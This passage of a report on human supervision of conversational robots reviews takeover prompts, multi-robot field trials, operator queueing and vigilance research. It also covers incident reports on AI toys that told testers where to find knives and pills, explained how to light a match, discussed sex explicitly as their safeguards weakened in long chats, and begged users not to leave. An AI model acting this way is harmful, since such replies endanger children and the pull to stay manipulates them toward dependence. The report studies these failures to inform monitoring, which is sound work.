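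Judging when to intervene is hard with other robots too. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes people supervising a robot that navigated on its own. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping. One said afterwards that the robot had stood still for some time and that they could have intervened sooner. Experienced participants gave the robot more time, but one who had stepped in to save time later thought the robot might have corrected itself.

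Operators get fewer clear signs of trouble from a conversation than from a robot that has stopped in a corridor. A long silence is one such sign, but a fluent false answer looks the same as a good one to anyone who doesn't know the facts, so an operator who waits for visible trouble will miss it.

### Takeover prompts

Kawai and colleagues decided that the software should tell the operator when to step in. Their character was an attentive listener. The user talked about something like a recent holiday, and the software preferred replies that expressed a feeling ("That's great!") or asked about a keyword in the user's sentence. When it could produce neither, it repeated a keyword or used a formula such as "I see". It sent the operator a takeover prompt if any of the following happened:

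1. The user was silent for more than four seconds.
2. Two of the user's turns in a row were less than 20 phonemes (speech sounds) long.
3. Three of the character's replies in a row were formulas.
4. None of the character's last four replies expressed a feeling or asked about a keyword.

The researchers chose these thresholds by testing them on recordings of earlier sessions. They wanted a prompt to appear in most sessions while the software still did most of the talking. They preferred simple rules to a machine-learning model so that the prompt could show the operator why it had appeared and what to fix.

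The researchers then compared three groups of 20 university students, each of whom talked to the character for eight minutes. In the first group, an operator spoke through the character the whole time. In the second, the software ran alone, and in the third, it ran with an operator who could take over only after a prompt. The students rated 19 statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers combined the ratings for 18 of them into five measures.

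The prompted operator scored significantly higher than the software alone for empathy and for interest in the user. Its averages for naturalness, satisfaction and timing were also higher, but not significantly. The full-time operator scored higher than both on all five measures.

The prompted operator achieved this with very little talking. The operator took over a median of 4.5 times per session (range 0 to 14), typically speaking for three seconds each time. On average, the operator spoke for 18.5 seconds, or about 4% of the session. The most favourable ratings were about the same with and without the operator, and the gain came mainly from having fewer very poor ones. This is useful for the owner of a public robot, because a few terrible conversations are a greater risk than many average ones.

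Sixteen of the 20 students in the prompted group experienced a takeover. Of these, 12 agreed that the takeovers had improved the conversation, and three disagreed. Eleven thought the number of takeovers was about right. They were less happy with the timing, with ten satisfied and four dissatisfied, perhaps partly because the operator sometimes had to wait for a chance to speak.

The number of takeovers in a session correlated slightly negatively with all the ratings, from -0.08 for naturalness to -0.32 for satisfaction. Kawai and colleagues conclude that the number of takeovers has little influence on what users think. But prompts occurred when a conversation was already going badly. If takeovers raised poor conversations to an average level, the correlation could be close to zero even though each takeover had helped.

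The experiment was also limited because the same person operated the character in every prompted session and knew the purpose of the study. Students in the prompted group knew that a person would be listening, which might by itself make a character seem more empathetic. Another group with an announced operator who never spoke would have separated this effect from that of the takeovers. The main experiment also had no operators who could step in whenever they liked, so the argument for prompting operators rather than letting them choose when to step in depends on a comparison with the pilots.

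These prompts would need changes for a robot receptionist that uses a language model. A language model can ask a follow-up question every time, so the rules about repetitive replies would rarely apply. The rule about short turns would apply too often, because a visitor who says "Room 310?" and then "Thanks" is in a hurry, not bored.

None of the four rules would detect a false answer either. If a visitor hears the wrong room number, says thank you and walks away, the conversation looks like a success. A prompt for false answers would have to use other evidence, such as low confidence in the speech recognition or a reply with no matching entry in the database. An owner who adopts prompts about boredom should also tell operators that the robot's answers can be wrong even when no prompt appears.

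### Operators alongside language models

Several newer experiments involve both an operator and a language model. In their study of smartphone sales and lessons, Mochizuki and colleagues also compared typed conversations in which an operator wrote every message with ones in which GPT-4 wrote half of them. The shared conversations scored higher on four of five measures with 20 sales customers, and on eight of ten with 17 learners.

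The researchers take this as evidence that one operator could serve several users without a loss of quality. However, they fixed GPT-4's share at half, so the operator did not decide when the model needed help. Users also preferred the conversations with less human writing, so the improvement may have come from GPT-4 rather than the collaboration. The comparison had no third group in which GPT-4 wrote everything, so it can't show whether the operator made the model's conversations better or worse.

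*A Comparative Study of Human-operated and AI-driven Guidance* (Guo, Mochizuki and colleagues, 2025) compares a human operator with a language model as the guide on a mobile robot. The comparison is relevant to whether the model can replace the person, but an owner deciding about monitoring must choose between a model with an operator watching and the same model without one.

The aquarium robots come closest to this arrangement. GPT-4o ran the conversations, and an operator in another room watched and took over by voice. The interface came from *Investigating the intervention in parallel conversations*, a 2023 study by members of the same group, who had used the approach for visitor guidance and casual talk. Before the aquarium trial, the operators practised takeovers and received a list of situations that called for one: questions the robot couldn't answer, stalled conversations, wrong answers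 or mishearings, and gestures or objects it couldn't deal with.

With that preparation, the operators took over 654 times in 28 days. This suggests that the reluctance in Kawai and colleagues' pilots is not inevitable, and that a short list of reasons may partly replace an automatic prompt. But the trial compared displays for the operator, and every robot had an operator. Yamashita and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers the operators missed, or how the same robots would have performed without an operator.

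No published laboratory experiment appears to have compared the same language-model robot with and without a supervising operator, so we don't know what share of a modern robot's mistakes an operator prevents. Researchers could measure this by planting known false answers among the robot's replies and counting how many the operator corrected before the user left. They would also have to count the good answers that the operator interrupted or made worse.

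### Whether users notice the operator

*AI or Human* used its concierge robot to test whether people can tell an operator from a language model. GPT-4o-mini chose the robot's words for half of the 34 participants, and a human operator chose them for the other half. Each participant had four interactions. In two they asked about a fictional university building, and in two they decided whether to hand over a package. The robot stayed in place for one interaction of each kind and moved around for the other. Participants knew from the start that either a person or an AI could be in control, and after each interaction they said which they thought it was.

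The researchers removed most of the obvious clues to whether an operator or the model was replying. The operators typed their replies, and the robot spoke them in the same synthetic voice it used for the model's. The operators and the model had the same information about the building, and the model had instructions not to reveal that it was an AI. To imitate typing, the software delayed the model's replies by one second plus about 0.3 seconds for each character of input, or about 13 seconds for a 40-character input.

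| Who chose the words | Participant answered "AI" | Participant answered "human" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 15 |
| Human operator | 50 | 18 |

The participants were right 71 times out of 136, or 52.21%, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.334). They mistook a human for an AI far more often than the reverse. The researchers suggest that the operators sounded mechanical because they were following guidelines, and their replies were indeed more formal than the model's. But the participants answered "AI" about three-quarters of the time whoever was in control, so most of them probably just expected a robot to run on AI.

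The study can't rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. Each participant judged the same hidden operator four times, so the 136 answers are not independent. Even if they were, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 61%.

Slow replies didn't reveal the operator. The researchers link delay to the impression of a machine, but participants selected "Response too slow" as a reason for similar shares of their "AI" answers (70 of 103, or 68%) and their "human" answers (20 of 33, or 61%). A pause while an operator types is therefore unlikely to help a visitor much in judging whether a human or an AI is replying.

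The model's inventions may not have helped participants recognise it either. In eight of 64 interactions, GPT-4o-mini made something up when it lacked the information, and in six of those eight the participant correctly answered "AI". The researchers conclude that the inventions revealed the machine, but participants recognised the model about as often across all its interactions (78%) as in those eight (75%). Eight cases are too few to settle the matter, but they give an owner no reason to expect visitors to spot an invented answer and discount it.

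An operator's own voice is easier to notice. Users in the KTH experiment had not been told about an operator. Afterwards, 42% said that a person might have controlled the headset version, and just over half of these mentioned the voice. In an earlier pilot with an expert operator, no user reported noticing human control, so the operator's skill may matter as well. Kawai and colleagues altered their operator's voice to resemble the synthetic one, but the change was still obvious to the students.

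Visitors can therefore mistake an operator's typed messages for the robot's own when they come in the robot's usual voice, but they often notice when an operator takes over by speaking. These results don't help a visitor detect an operator who only reads the log, so the visitor will know about that operator only if the owner says so.

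## Field trials with one operator and several robots

Field trials can show how often a robot needs its operator when the public uses it, and whether the operator responds in time. Commuters, unlike laboratory volunteers who have agreed to talk to a robot for several minutes, will walk away if help is slow to arrive. Field trials also matter for cost, because if one operator can look after only one robot, the owner might as well put that person at the desk instead of a robot.

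### A robot that called its operator at a train station

Shiomi and colleagues put a 1.2-metre humanoid robot at the foot of a stairway in a railway terminal for six days. It greeted people, played with children and gave directions to 38 nearby places. The dialogue ran on 1,311 hand-written rules about which behaviour could follow which, and the speech recogniser had a vocabulary of about 100 words. The trial shows how much help one robot needed, but not how an operator copes with several, because it used only one.

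The operator didn't follow the conversations. A symbol on the operator's screen turned red when the software requested help, and only then did the operator listen in and choose what the robot should do next. The software sent a request in any of these situations:

- A motor overloaded, or something pressed a touch sensor for more than five seconds.
- The speech recogniser picked up a complaint such as "That's not right".
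- The robot had offered directions twice and detected no answer.
- The robot had gone through more than ten behaviours without getting to directions.
- The robot had gone through its directions routine three or more times in a row.

The researchers alternated periods with and without the operator. The robot gave at least one correct set of directions to 29.9% of 77 visitors by itself and to 68.1% of 91 visitors with the operator on call. Most of the remaining failures involved visitors who left before the operator took over.

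The robot did so badly alone mainly because of poor speech recognition. The recogniser had been more than 90% accurate in laboratory noise, but at the station it got only 334 of 1,571 utterances right (21.3%). Today's recognisers are much better, so an operator would probably add less to a modern robot's success rate. The drop in accuracy is still a good reason to test a robot receptionist in its own lobby before deciding how much help it needs.

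To judge the software's requests for help, the researchers counted a visitor as needing the operator if the visitor looked at the robot in silence for 10 seconds after it spoke, or asked for directions twice. This happened 85 times. The software called the operator within 10 seconds in 32 cases, within 20 seconds in 61, and before the visitor left in 72 (84.7%). It also called the operator in 23 of the 490 situations where nobody needed help (4.7%).

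The 84.7% figure overstates how well the mechanism worked, because the test mostly covered silence and repeated questions, which are roughly what the software was built to detect. When the recogniser got the destination wrong, the robot gave directions to the wrong place and sent no request. The researchers mention that this happened but don't count the cases.

They also report that the operator controlled the robot for 25% of the experiment. This doesn't show that one person could manage four robots, because nobody was talking to the robot for more than half of the experiment.

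| | Seconds | Share of time with visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Whole experiment with the operator on call | 45,900 | |
| Nobody interacting with the robot | 25,822 | |
| Robot interacting by itself | 8,551 | 43% |
| Operator in control | 11,527 | 57% |

When people were using the robot, it ran without the operator for less than half the time. One operator with four such robots would have little to do until a train arrived and all four had visitors, when several would probably need help at once. Shiomi and colleagues hoped that a few operators would eventually control hundreds of robots, but by their own figures the system was still far from that.

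The 57% is high partly because the system was designed to keep the operator in control after a request until the visitor left, even if the problem took one sentence to fix. In Kawai and colleagues' laboratory experiment, the prompted operator typically handed back control after a few seconds. The operator of a receptionist robot should probably also hand back control as soon as the visitor has an answer.

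Visitors rated the robot with an operator higher for its explanations, understanding and naturalness, though not for safety. Some complained about having to wait for a response. Many were testing the robot rather than looking for directions, for example by asking the way to a vending machine a few metres away. People who need directions to catch a train may well be less willing to wait.

### Two booths and one operator at an aquarium

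In *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations*, Sakai, Kawata and colleagues (2024) put one operator in charge of two conversations at once. Their trial ran from 18 to 30 November 2021 at Nifrel, an aquarium and museum in Osaka. Two booths near the exit each held a pair of small robots, which asked visitors what they had liked and then recommended something from the shop. The researchers hired two women who had never worked at Nifrel, and each looked after both booths by herself.

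The autonomous dialogue was scripted. The software searched each answer for listed ways of saying yes or no, picked out content words and put item names into templates. It used no large language model, unlike Yamashita and colleagues' separate aquarium trial, which used GPT-4o.

The second robot in each booth was there to buy the operator time. A conversation went like this:

1. The two robots asked about the visitor's experiences and preferences. After each round of questions, the software sent the operator three suggested souvenirs.
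2. The operator chose one and pressed a button to request control.
3. The robots talked to each other. One might mention that the visitor liked white tigers and ask the other to suggest something suitable.
4. The operator's microphone switched on, and she answered through the second robot, with software altering her voice.
5. She pressed another button when she had finished, and the software carried on.

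From the exchange in step 3, the operator learned what she most needed to know and got a question to answer, so she could start without reading the whole history. She could also press buttons that made the first robot ask something useful, such as the price. In one busy hour that the researchers analysed, operators used these buttons about twice per conversation.

The operator had a time limit for choosing a souvenir. If she missed it, the robots held their usual exchange without her, and the second robot recommended something from a template. The visitor still got a complete conversation, so the same rule could also cover a lost connection.

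This rule applied fairly often. On the days with an operator, visitors completed 366 conversations, and the operator made the recommendation in 286 of them (78%). When both booths were busy, she finished the first recommendation 194 times and started the second in 148 of those cases (76.3%). In the other 46, the network was unstable or she couldn't start the second promptly.

In all, 708 visitors took part. The researchers excluded people who stopped early, skipped the questionnaire or filled it in more than once. That left 391 people, of whom 213 heard the scripted recommendation and 178 heard the operator's.

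The paper's summary reports that visitors were more satisfied when the operator was involved, but the evidence is mixed. In the questionnaire, she made no significant difference to direct ratings of satisfaction, or to ratings of how well the robots seemed to understand, how natural the recommendation sounded or how intrusive it felt. Visitors did express a greater wish to buy something when she was involved.

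The claim about satisfaction is based on a different question, in which visitors rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the robots to a friend. With the operator, fewer people answered between 0 and 6 and more answered 7 or 8. The operator therefore seems to have prevented poor experiences more than she created excellent ones, much as in Kawai and colleagues' laboratory. Sakai and colleagues think the direct question showed no difference because visitors enjoyed meeting the robots and having their picture taken, regardless of who made the recommendation to them.

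Some of the benefit may have come from shorter questioning rather than from what the operator said. She could cut the questions short, so her visitors reached the recommendation after 104 seconds on average, compared with 203 seconds for the others. Longer questioning was associated with lower ratings for naturalness. A script with fewer questions might have gained part of the same advantage without an operator.

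When an operator had trouble managing a conversation, the researchers switched it to the autonomous condition, so that group may have included more of the busiest moments. Every booth had two robots, so the trial can't show how much the exchange between them helped.

A receptionist robot working alone could adapt the exchange between robots by repeating the visitor's question aloud ("You're looking for Dr Silva's office, is that right?") while the operator joins. This would give the operator a few extra seconds and the gist of the conversation, and let the visitor correct a misheard name.

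### Shops, job interviews and a café

Researchers had put one person in charge of several talking robots well before the aquarium trial. Glas, Kanda and colleagues built a system in which one operator controlled up to four robots (*Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots*, 2008). In their later field trial, four robots both talked and moved around (*Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots*, 2009). These systems also predate language models.

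One operator can handle the movement of several robots more easily than their conversations. A robot can wait in a corridor for a few seconds without bothering anyone, but a person who has just asked a question expects an answer. The operator can also glance across four video pictures but can hardly follow four voices. *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) identifies listening to several conversations at once as a difficulty particular to this kind of work.

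Shiomi and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to schedule the robots' conversations so that they are less likely to need the operator at the same time. Conversations at a shop or an information desk follow patterns, so software can often predict when a robot is about to ask a question that it can't handle alone. If the operator is busy, the robot can say something else first.

In *How many social robots can one operator control?* (2011), Zheng, Glas and colleagues treat the number of robots per operator, which engineers call fan-out, as something to calculate before installation. For robots that explore or search, a common estimate divides the time a robot stays useful after an instruction by the time the operator needs to give one. Zheng and colleagues argue that a team of social robots also needs a measure of customer satisfaction, because a robot can work perfectly and still keep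 a customer waiting. They simulated a team on this basis and then tried the robots in a shopping mall. In *Designing and Implementing a Human–Robot Team for Social Interactions* (2013), the group added models of when the operator acts and used simulation to compare ways of assigning the operator to robots.

Job interviews are easier for one operator to run in parallel, because the interviewer asks most of the questions and the candidate does most of the talking. A candidate also has a strong reason to stay, unlike a visitor to a lobby. In *Simultaneous Job Interview System Using Multiple Semi-autonomous Agents*, Kawai, Muraki and colleagues (2022) had one interviewer hold one-on-one interviews with three candidates at the same time. According to Sakai and colleagues, responses were more appropriate in the pilot than with a system that had no person.

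A café in Tokyo tried having one operator run five robots without dialogue software. People whose illnesses or disabilities make it hard to leave home work there as waiters through small robots, normally one robot each. Kawaguchi, Barbareschi and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel avatar long-term experiment using multiple robotic avatars*, describe 46 sessions over 15 days with nine of these operators. The operators greeted customers at the door through one robot, showed them around through others and served them at a table while another robot brought the drinks. The paper was not peer reviewed.

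The operators reported feeling more in control and less tired as they got used to the system, but they still felt less in control than they usually did with one robot. They had smaller video pictures, fewer gestures to choose from and two robots to think about at once. All nine said they would use the system in their normal work. Some had come to like having several views of the café, because they could see where customers needed help.

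Several operators also failed to notice straight away when somebody spoke to a robot they weren't using, and they asked for an alert. These robots have no software to answer in the operator's place, so the customer gets no reply. A robot running a language model would have answered, which would make the customer less impatient but hide the missed conversation from the operator.

### Language-model robots at the Osaka Expo

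*Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces*, published in 2026, reports a six-day public demonstration at the World Expo in Osaka in August 2025. The demonstration used two Telecos, small robots on wheeled bases with a face on a screen. Each conversation was with one visitor and lasted about five minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the second robot's remarks, and the operator could ask that robot to give support, request more details from the visitor or suggest something different.

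Hitzmann (2024) describes the Teleco platform as a way for one person to control several robots at once. At the Expo, however, both robots served the same visitor. The operator had only one conversation to manage, so the demonstration doesn't show how many visitors one person could serve.

The trial shows a problem with robots that speak only on command. Some visitors turned and talked to the second robot. Its microphone was off and its software had no instruction from the operator, so the robot said nothing and the conversation stalled. The language model could have produced an answer, but the designers had made the robot speak only when the operator pressed a button.

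For privacy reasons, the researchers collected no data from visitors at the Expo and made no formal evaluation. They didn't count the conversations with the Telecos, but they counted 513 interactions in the same building with ERICA, a humanlike robot that also used GPT-4.1 and for which the paper describes no operator. The researchers report that most visitors' speech was recognisable despite the noise. They didn't measure whether the interactions succeeded, so an owner can't tell from this trial whether an operator would have improved them.

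Few intervention rates seem to be available for robots with language models. The 654 takeovers in Yamashita and colleagues' trial average about 23 a day, but this count alone doesn't give the share of conversations that needed help. In research on robot teams more generally, *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) finds several ways to involve a person, from approving plans to answering requests for help. None of the studies it reviews measures how the person's mental load grows with the number of robots.

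The trials with usable rates used older dialogue software. Language models have probably reduced the number of questions that a robot has no reply to. They have also made it harder to count the conversations that need an operator, because false answers are easy to miss.

### Can one operator serve five customers?

Kawahara and colleagues describe their estimate of five customers per operator as an extremely simple scenario and a goal of their project. With software handling 80% of the dialogue, the five customers together need all of the operator's time, so their requests would have to arrive with no gaps or overlaps.

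If the customers instead need help independently of one another, nobody needs it 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and exactly one customer does 41% of the time (5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴). Two or more need it at once the remaining 26% of the time.

When one customer needs help, the chance that at least one of the other four needs it too is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

| Customers per operator | Two or more need help at once | A customer who needs help finds another needing it | Share of the needed help that goes unmet |
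|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 36% | 19% |
| 4 | 18% | 49% | 26% |
| 5 | 26% | 59% | 33% |

The last column assumes that the operator helps one customer at a time and that nobody waits. With five customers, the operator is idle a third of the time, and customers don't get a third of the help they need.

The aquarium trial gives a rough check on the row for two customers. Completed conversations lasted 359 seconds on average, and the operator was busy for 81 of those seconds, or 23%, counting from her first button press to her last. By the same reasoning, when one booth needed her, she should have been busy with the other 23% of the time. She missed the second booth in 24% of cases. The match is partly luck, since network faults caused some of the misses, but it suggests that the arithmetic is about right for two booths.

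The arithmetic is probably too optimistic for five customers, because people who need help while the operator is busy will wait, and the queue makes the next person wait longer. In a standard queueing model with random gaps between requests and random lengths of help, a customer who needs help finds the operator busy 69% of the time, not 59%. The average wait is about 1.24 times as long as the average takeover. If takeovers last 81 seconds, as at the aquarium, the average wait is about 100 seconds, and many visitors to a reception desk would have left by then.

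Sakai and colleagues suggest choosing the number of booths with the Erlang C formula, which was developed for early telephone exchanges to estimate how many callers will have to wait. With a single operator, the formula gives a chance of waiting equal to the share of time the operator is busy. In the aquarium's busiest hour, 17 conversations at 81 seconds each would have kept the operator busy for 23 minutes, or 38% of the hour. Doubling the number of equally busy booths would raise this to 77%. The formula assumes a large crowd of callers, so it overstates the waiting with only a few robots, but an owner can use it to spot a plan that clearly won't work.

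The calculation for five customers also assumes that they need help independently of one another. In practice, every robot gets visitors at once when a train arrives, a lecture ends or term begins. If the database has the wrong room for Dr Silva, all five receptionists give the same wrong answer. An operator who copes well on an ordinary day can therefore fail when several robots need help at the same time.

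Operators also need time to switch between conversations. At the aquarium, the shortest gap between the end of one recommendation and the start of the next was nine seconds, and the researchers suspect that operators needed this time to understand the new conversation. Twenty short requests an hour therefore take more of an operator's time than four long ones with the same total length. This is one reason to give operators summaries like those tested in laboratory experiments.

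The operator also has to choose whom to help first. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), writing about robots in general in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, point out that in urgent work a team performs worse when the operator attends to the right task too late. In Kawahara and colleagues' pilot, software made the choice for three users at a time, ranking silence above unsuitable replies and unsuitable replies above boredom. That order suits friendly conversation, but at a reception desk a visitor who has just been told the wrong way to the fire exit should come before one who has gone quiet.

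The software in that pilot decided once a minute whether to move the operator to another user. It was 68.4% accurate at judging whether a reply was suitable and 70.0% accurate at judging whether the user was interested. Its errors either send the operator to a user who is fine or leave a user in trouble without the operator. Half of the pilot's 18 students talked to the software without an operator. Kawahara and colleagues report higher scores with the operator for understanding, smoothness and satisfaction, but they tested no more than three users at once.

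Some of the omitted factors reduce the operator's load. Robots often stand idle, so five robots rarely have five customers at once. Software can delay a difficult question until the operator is free, or keep the visitor talking for a few seconds. If each of five customers needed help only 4% of the time, roughly the share in Kawai and colleagues' laboratory, a customer who needed help would find at least one other customer needing it 15% of the time. An owner can lower the share by fixing the questions that cause most of the requests.

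All these calculations assume that the operator knows who needs help, which is reasonable for silence and repeated questions but not for errors that nobody reports. To catch a false answer from a language model, the operator has to listen to it, and can properly follow only one conversation at a time. With five conversations in progress, the operator hears about a fifth of what the robots say. One operator might therefore manage several robot receptionists when answering requests for help, but only about one when checking every answer as the robot speaks it.

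## Incident reports and the limits of human monitoring

No maker of talking toys could pay an operator to listen to each one. Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 of its small robots for children, according to an Ars Technica article from May 2026 reposted on SoylentNews. Many talking toys use the same kind of language model as a modern robot receptionist, so they give some idea of how such a model behaves in a robot that nobody is monitoring. Anyone can buy a toy and test it, which is probably why the best-documented failures from 2025 and 2026 come from toys rather than lobby robots.

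### What the toys said

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, which bought four toys and got three of them to work. The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o by default. When a tester asked where to find knives, Kumma suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block. It also said where to find pills and matches, and when running a model from the French company Mistral, it explained how to light a match.

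In short chats about sex or drugs, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. In chats lasting ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex in explicit detail and brought up new sexual topics by itself.

Parents had no way of finding out. FoloToy advertised a web page where they could "monitor your child's experience", but the page gave them no information about how the child used the bear. OpenAI told the testers that it monitors its services for violations of its rules. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) confirms that OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after the consumer group had published its findings.

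FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and announced a safety audit of all its products (Futurism, *Bear Market*). A week later, its Kumma teddy bear was back on sale with what the company called upgraded filters (Fox News, *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*). The consumer group tested the bear again that December and found that it no longer explained matches or sexual kinks (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). In the group's 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for a long time.

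Two of the seven toys tested did badly. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives, and that both the panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers. Alilo had announced a "rigorous and detailed review" after the bunny failed in 2025, but it failed again in these tests.

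The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Both might have passed a five-minute test. The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on didn't restore its safeguards. A small child could therefore continue a conversation that an older brother or sister had started.

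The testers were adults trying to make the toys fail. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media for families, judged 27% of the AI toy outputs in its own tests inappropriate for children. We cannot tell from either group's results how often a child who is just playing hears such things.

### Bondu's exposed chat logs

Bondu makes a talking toy for children aged three to nine. In January 2026 two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, found that they could open the company's web console with an ordinary Gmail account. The console held more than 50,000 transcripts, covering virtually every conversation children had had with the toy, along with the children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, and the names of their relatives. US Senator Hassan (2026) summarises the findings in a letter to Bondu.

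Bondu shut the console down quickly and said it had found no evidence of misuse by anyone other than the researchers, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. One of the researchers said Bondu's whole team had access to the data because they all shared customer support.

People at Bondu could read the conversations but may not have been checking them. Hassan asked what monitoring the company did, whether it looked for signs of violence against children, and how many cases it had reported to the police. She also asked whether it checked for evidence of a crime before a parent deleted a log. If a company keeps everything for that purpose, a leak can expose more data.

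Curio, which makes a talking toy rocket called Grok, says it deletes audio promptly and keeps transcripts for 90 days, though parents can delete them sooner. This limits how much a leak could expose but leaves three months in which someone could notice a problem. The Bondu case shows that keeping logs can cause harm, so the owner of a robot receptionist who never reads them takes on that risk for little benefit.

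### Seconds, minutes and days

How much a monitor can do about a failure depends on how soon the harm follows.

| Failure | Time left to act | Measure that could be quick enough | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence | Seconds | Automatic filtering | Evidence from repeated toy tests, with mixed results |
| Harmful sentence | Seconds | Approval before speech | Reasoning from the timing |
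| False direction | Minutes | Live monitoring | Reasoning, because field trials haven't counted the errors that operators miss |
| Dependence or distress | Days or weeks | Later review of logs | Reasoning |

In its answer about knives, the toy bear Kumma says "kitchen drawer" after 23 words, or about nine seconds at 150 words a minute. An operator who was already listening and had a stop button could have cut the bear off in time, but one who was distracted for ten seconds could not. Approving each sentence before the bear speaks would remove the need to react quickly, but it makes no sense for a toy, because a parent who had to do that could talk to the child instead.

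Most robots therefore depend on automatic filtering. Kumma's improvement is encouraging because the same group tested it before and after the changes, but it doesn't prove that the filters were responsible. FoloToy may also have changed other things, including the language model. The Alilo bunny shows why a maker's claim to have fixed a toy needs checking. Filters can also work for one topic and not another. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that the Ebloma ILY Yeti mostly refused to discuss mature subjects but still suggested where to find dangerous objects.

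OpenAI said in August 2025 that parts of its models' safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. The Miko 3 robot remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, and Murray and colleagues think this limited the ways inappropriate topics could come up. A robot receptionist could easily get some of this protection by clearing the model's memory after each visitor, though the panda shows that the owner should check that the memory is gone.

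A filter that checks only the robot's replies would miss some errors. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and then chatted about the game's dance moves. Nothing in that reply was obscene or dangerous, and a parent could see the speech recognition error only because the robot displayed what it had heard.

The toy tests didn't cover false directions. The closest evidence is from Shiomi and colleagues' train station trial, where the robot misheard a destination and sent visitors the wrong way without any call to the operator. A visitor to a university might walk for three minutes before reaching the wrong office. But the operator can correct the mistake through the robot only until the visitor leaves the desk, perhaps five or ten seconds after the answer. After that, the operator would have to call the guard.

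Dependence takes longer to show. When a tester asked Miko 3 how it would feel if she left, it said it would be "very sad". When a tester was leaving Curio's Grok, it said "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together. In a University of Cambridge study published in March 2026, one girl told another Curio toy, Gabbo, that she loved it, and a boy called it his friend. A single session can't show whether such affection is harmless or will crowd out other friendships, but a record of several weeks might at least show that a child is playing alone with the toy more often.

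That record has to be accurate. In a week when testers used Miko 3 for more than an hour, its app reported 19 minutes. Parents who paid for a subscription could also set a daily limit in the app, but it applied only to features on the phone. When the testers set it to 30 minutes, the robot kept running after that. Curio gave parents full real-time transcripts, which the testers found reasonably accurate. A parent in the next room could read one and walk over, but none of the toys sent alerts about worrying topics or let parents switch them off remotely.

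Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers can spot dependence by reading logs early enough to help. Reading all 50,000 of Bondu's transcripts at two minutes each would also take one person about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks of full-time work. A random sample of 500 would take 17 hours, but if one conversation in 1,000 had gone badly wrong, the sample would have only a 39% chance of including one. A reviewer would therefore need software to pick out suspicious conversations first.

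Testing before sale may do more than either kind of reading. A child takes weeks to become dependent on a robot, but the testers heard Miko 3 beg them to stay as soon as they tried to leave. By 2026, according to KERO, the robot no longer tried to keep users from leaving, and parents could switch off its chatbot while keeping its preloaded games and stories.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

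A robot at a reception desk, unlike a toy, can have a live operator, but if the robot works well, the operator has very little to do. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Because the machine normally does the work, the person gets out of practice, yet has to step in when the situation is unusually hard.

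The same would happen to the operator of a robot receptionist. After three weeks without answering a visitor, the operator may not know that Dr Silva has moved, and can't correct the robot's answer without knowing it is false.

Bainbridge also pointed out that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display on which little happens. She relied on research that began with wartime radar. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one each second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three.

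People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

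If operators of conversational robots behaved the same way, they would miss a larger share of errors as the robot improved. If a robot gave 10 false answers in every 100, its operator would miss about 1.6 of them. If it gave only 1, the operator would miss 0.3. Visitors would still be much better off with the better robot, but its operator would catch 0.7 errors per 100 answers instead of 8.4, for the same wages.

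Watching automation while doing something else is harder still. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people fly a simple simulator and manage its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. People noticed about a third of the faults the software missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected the failures efficiently in both cases.

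None of these experiments involved a conversation, so their numbers don't apply directly to conversational robots. An operator's attention may last longer, because a conversation between a robot and a visitor is more interesting than a pointer on a dial. But the operator can't tell a false room number from a true one by how it sounds, as an observer could tell a double jump from a single one by how it looked.

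### Helping the operator stay alert

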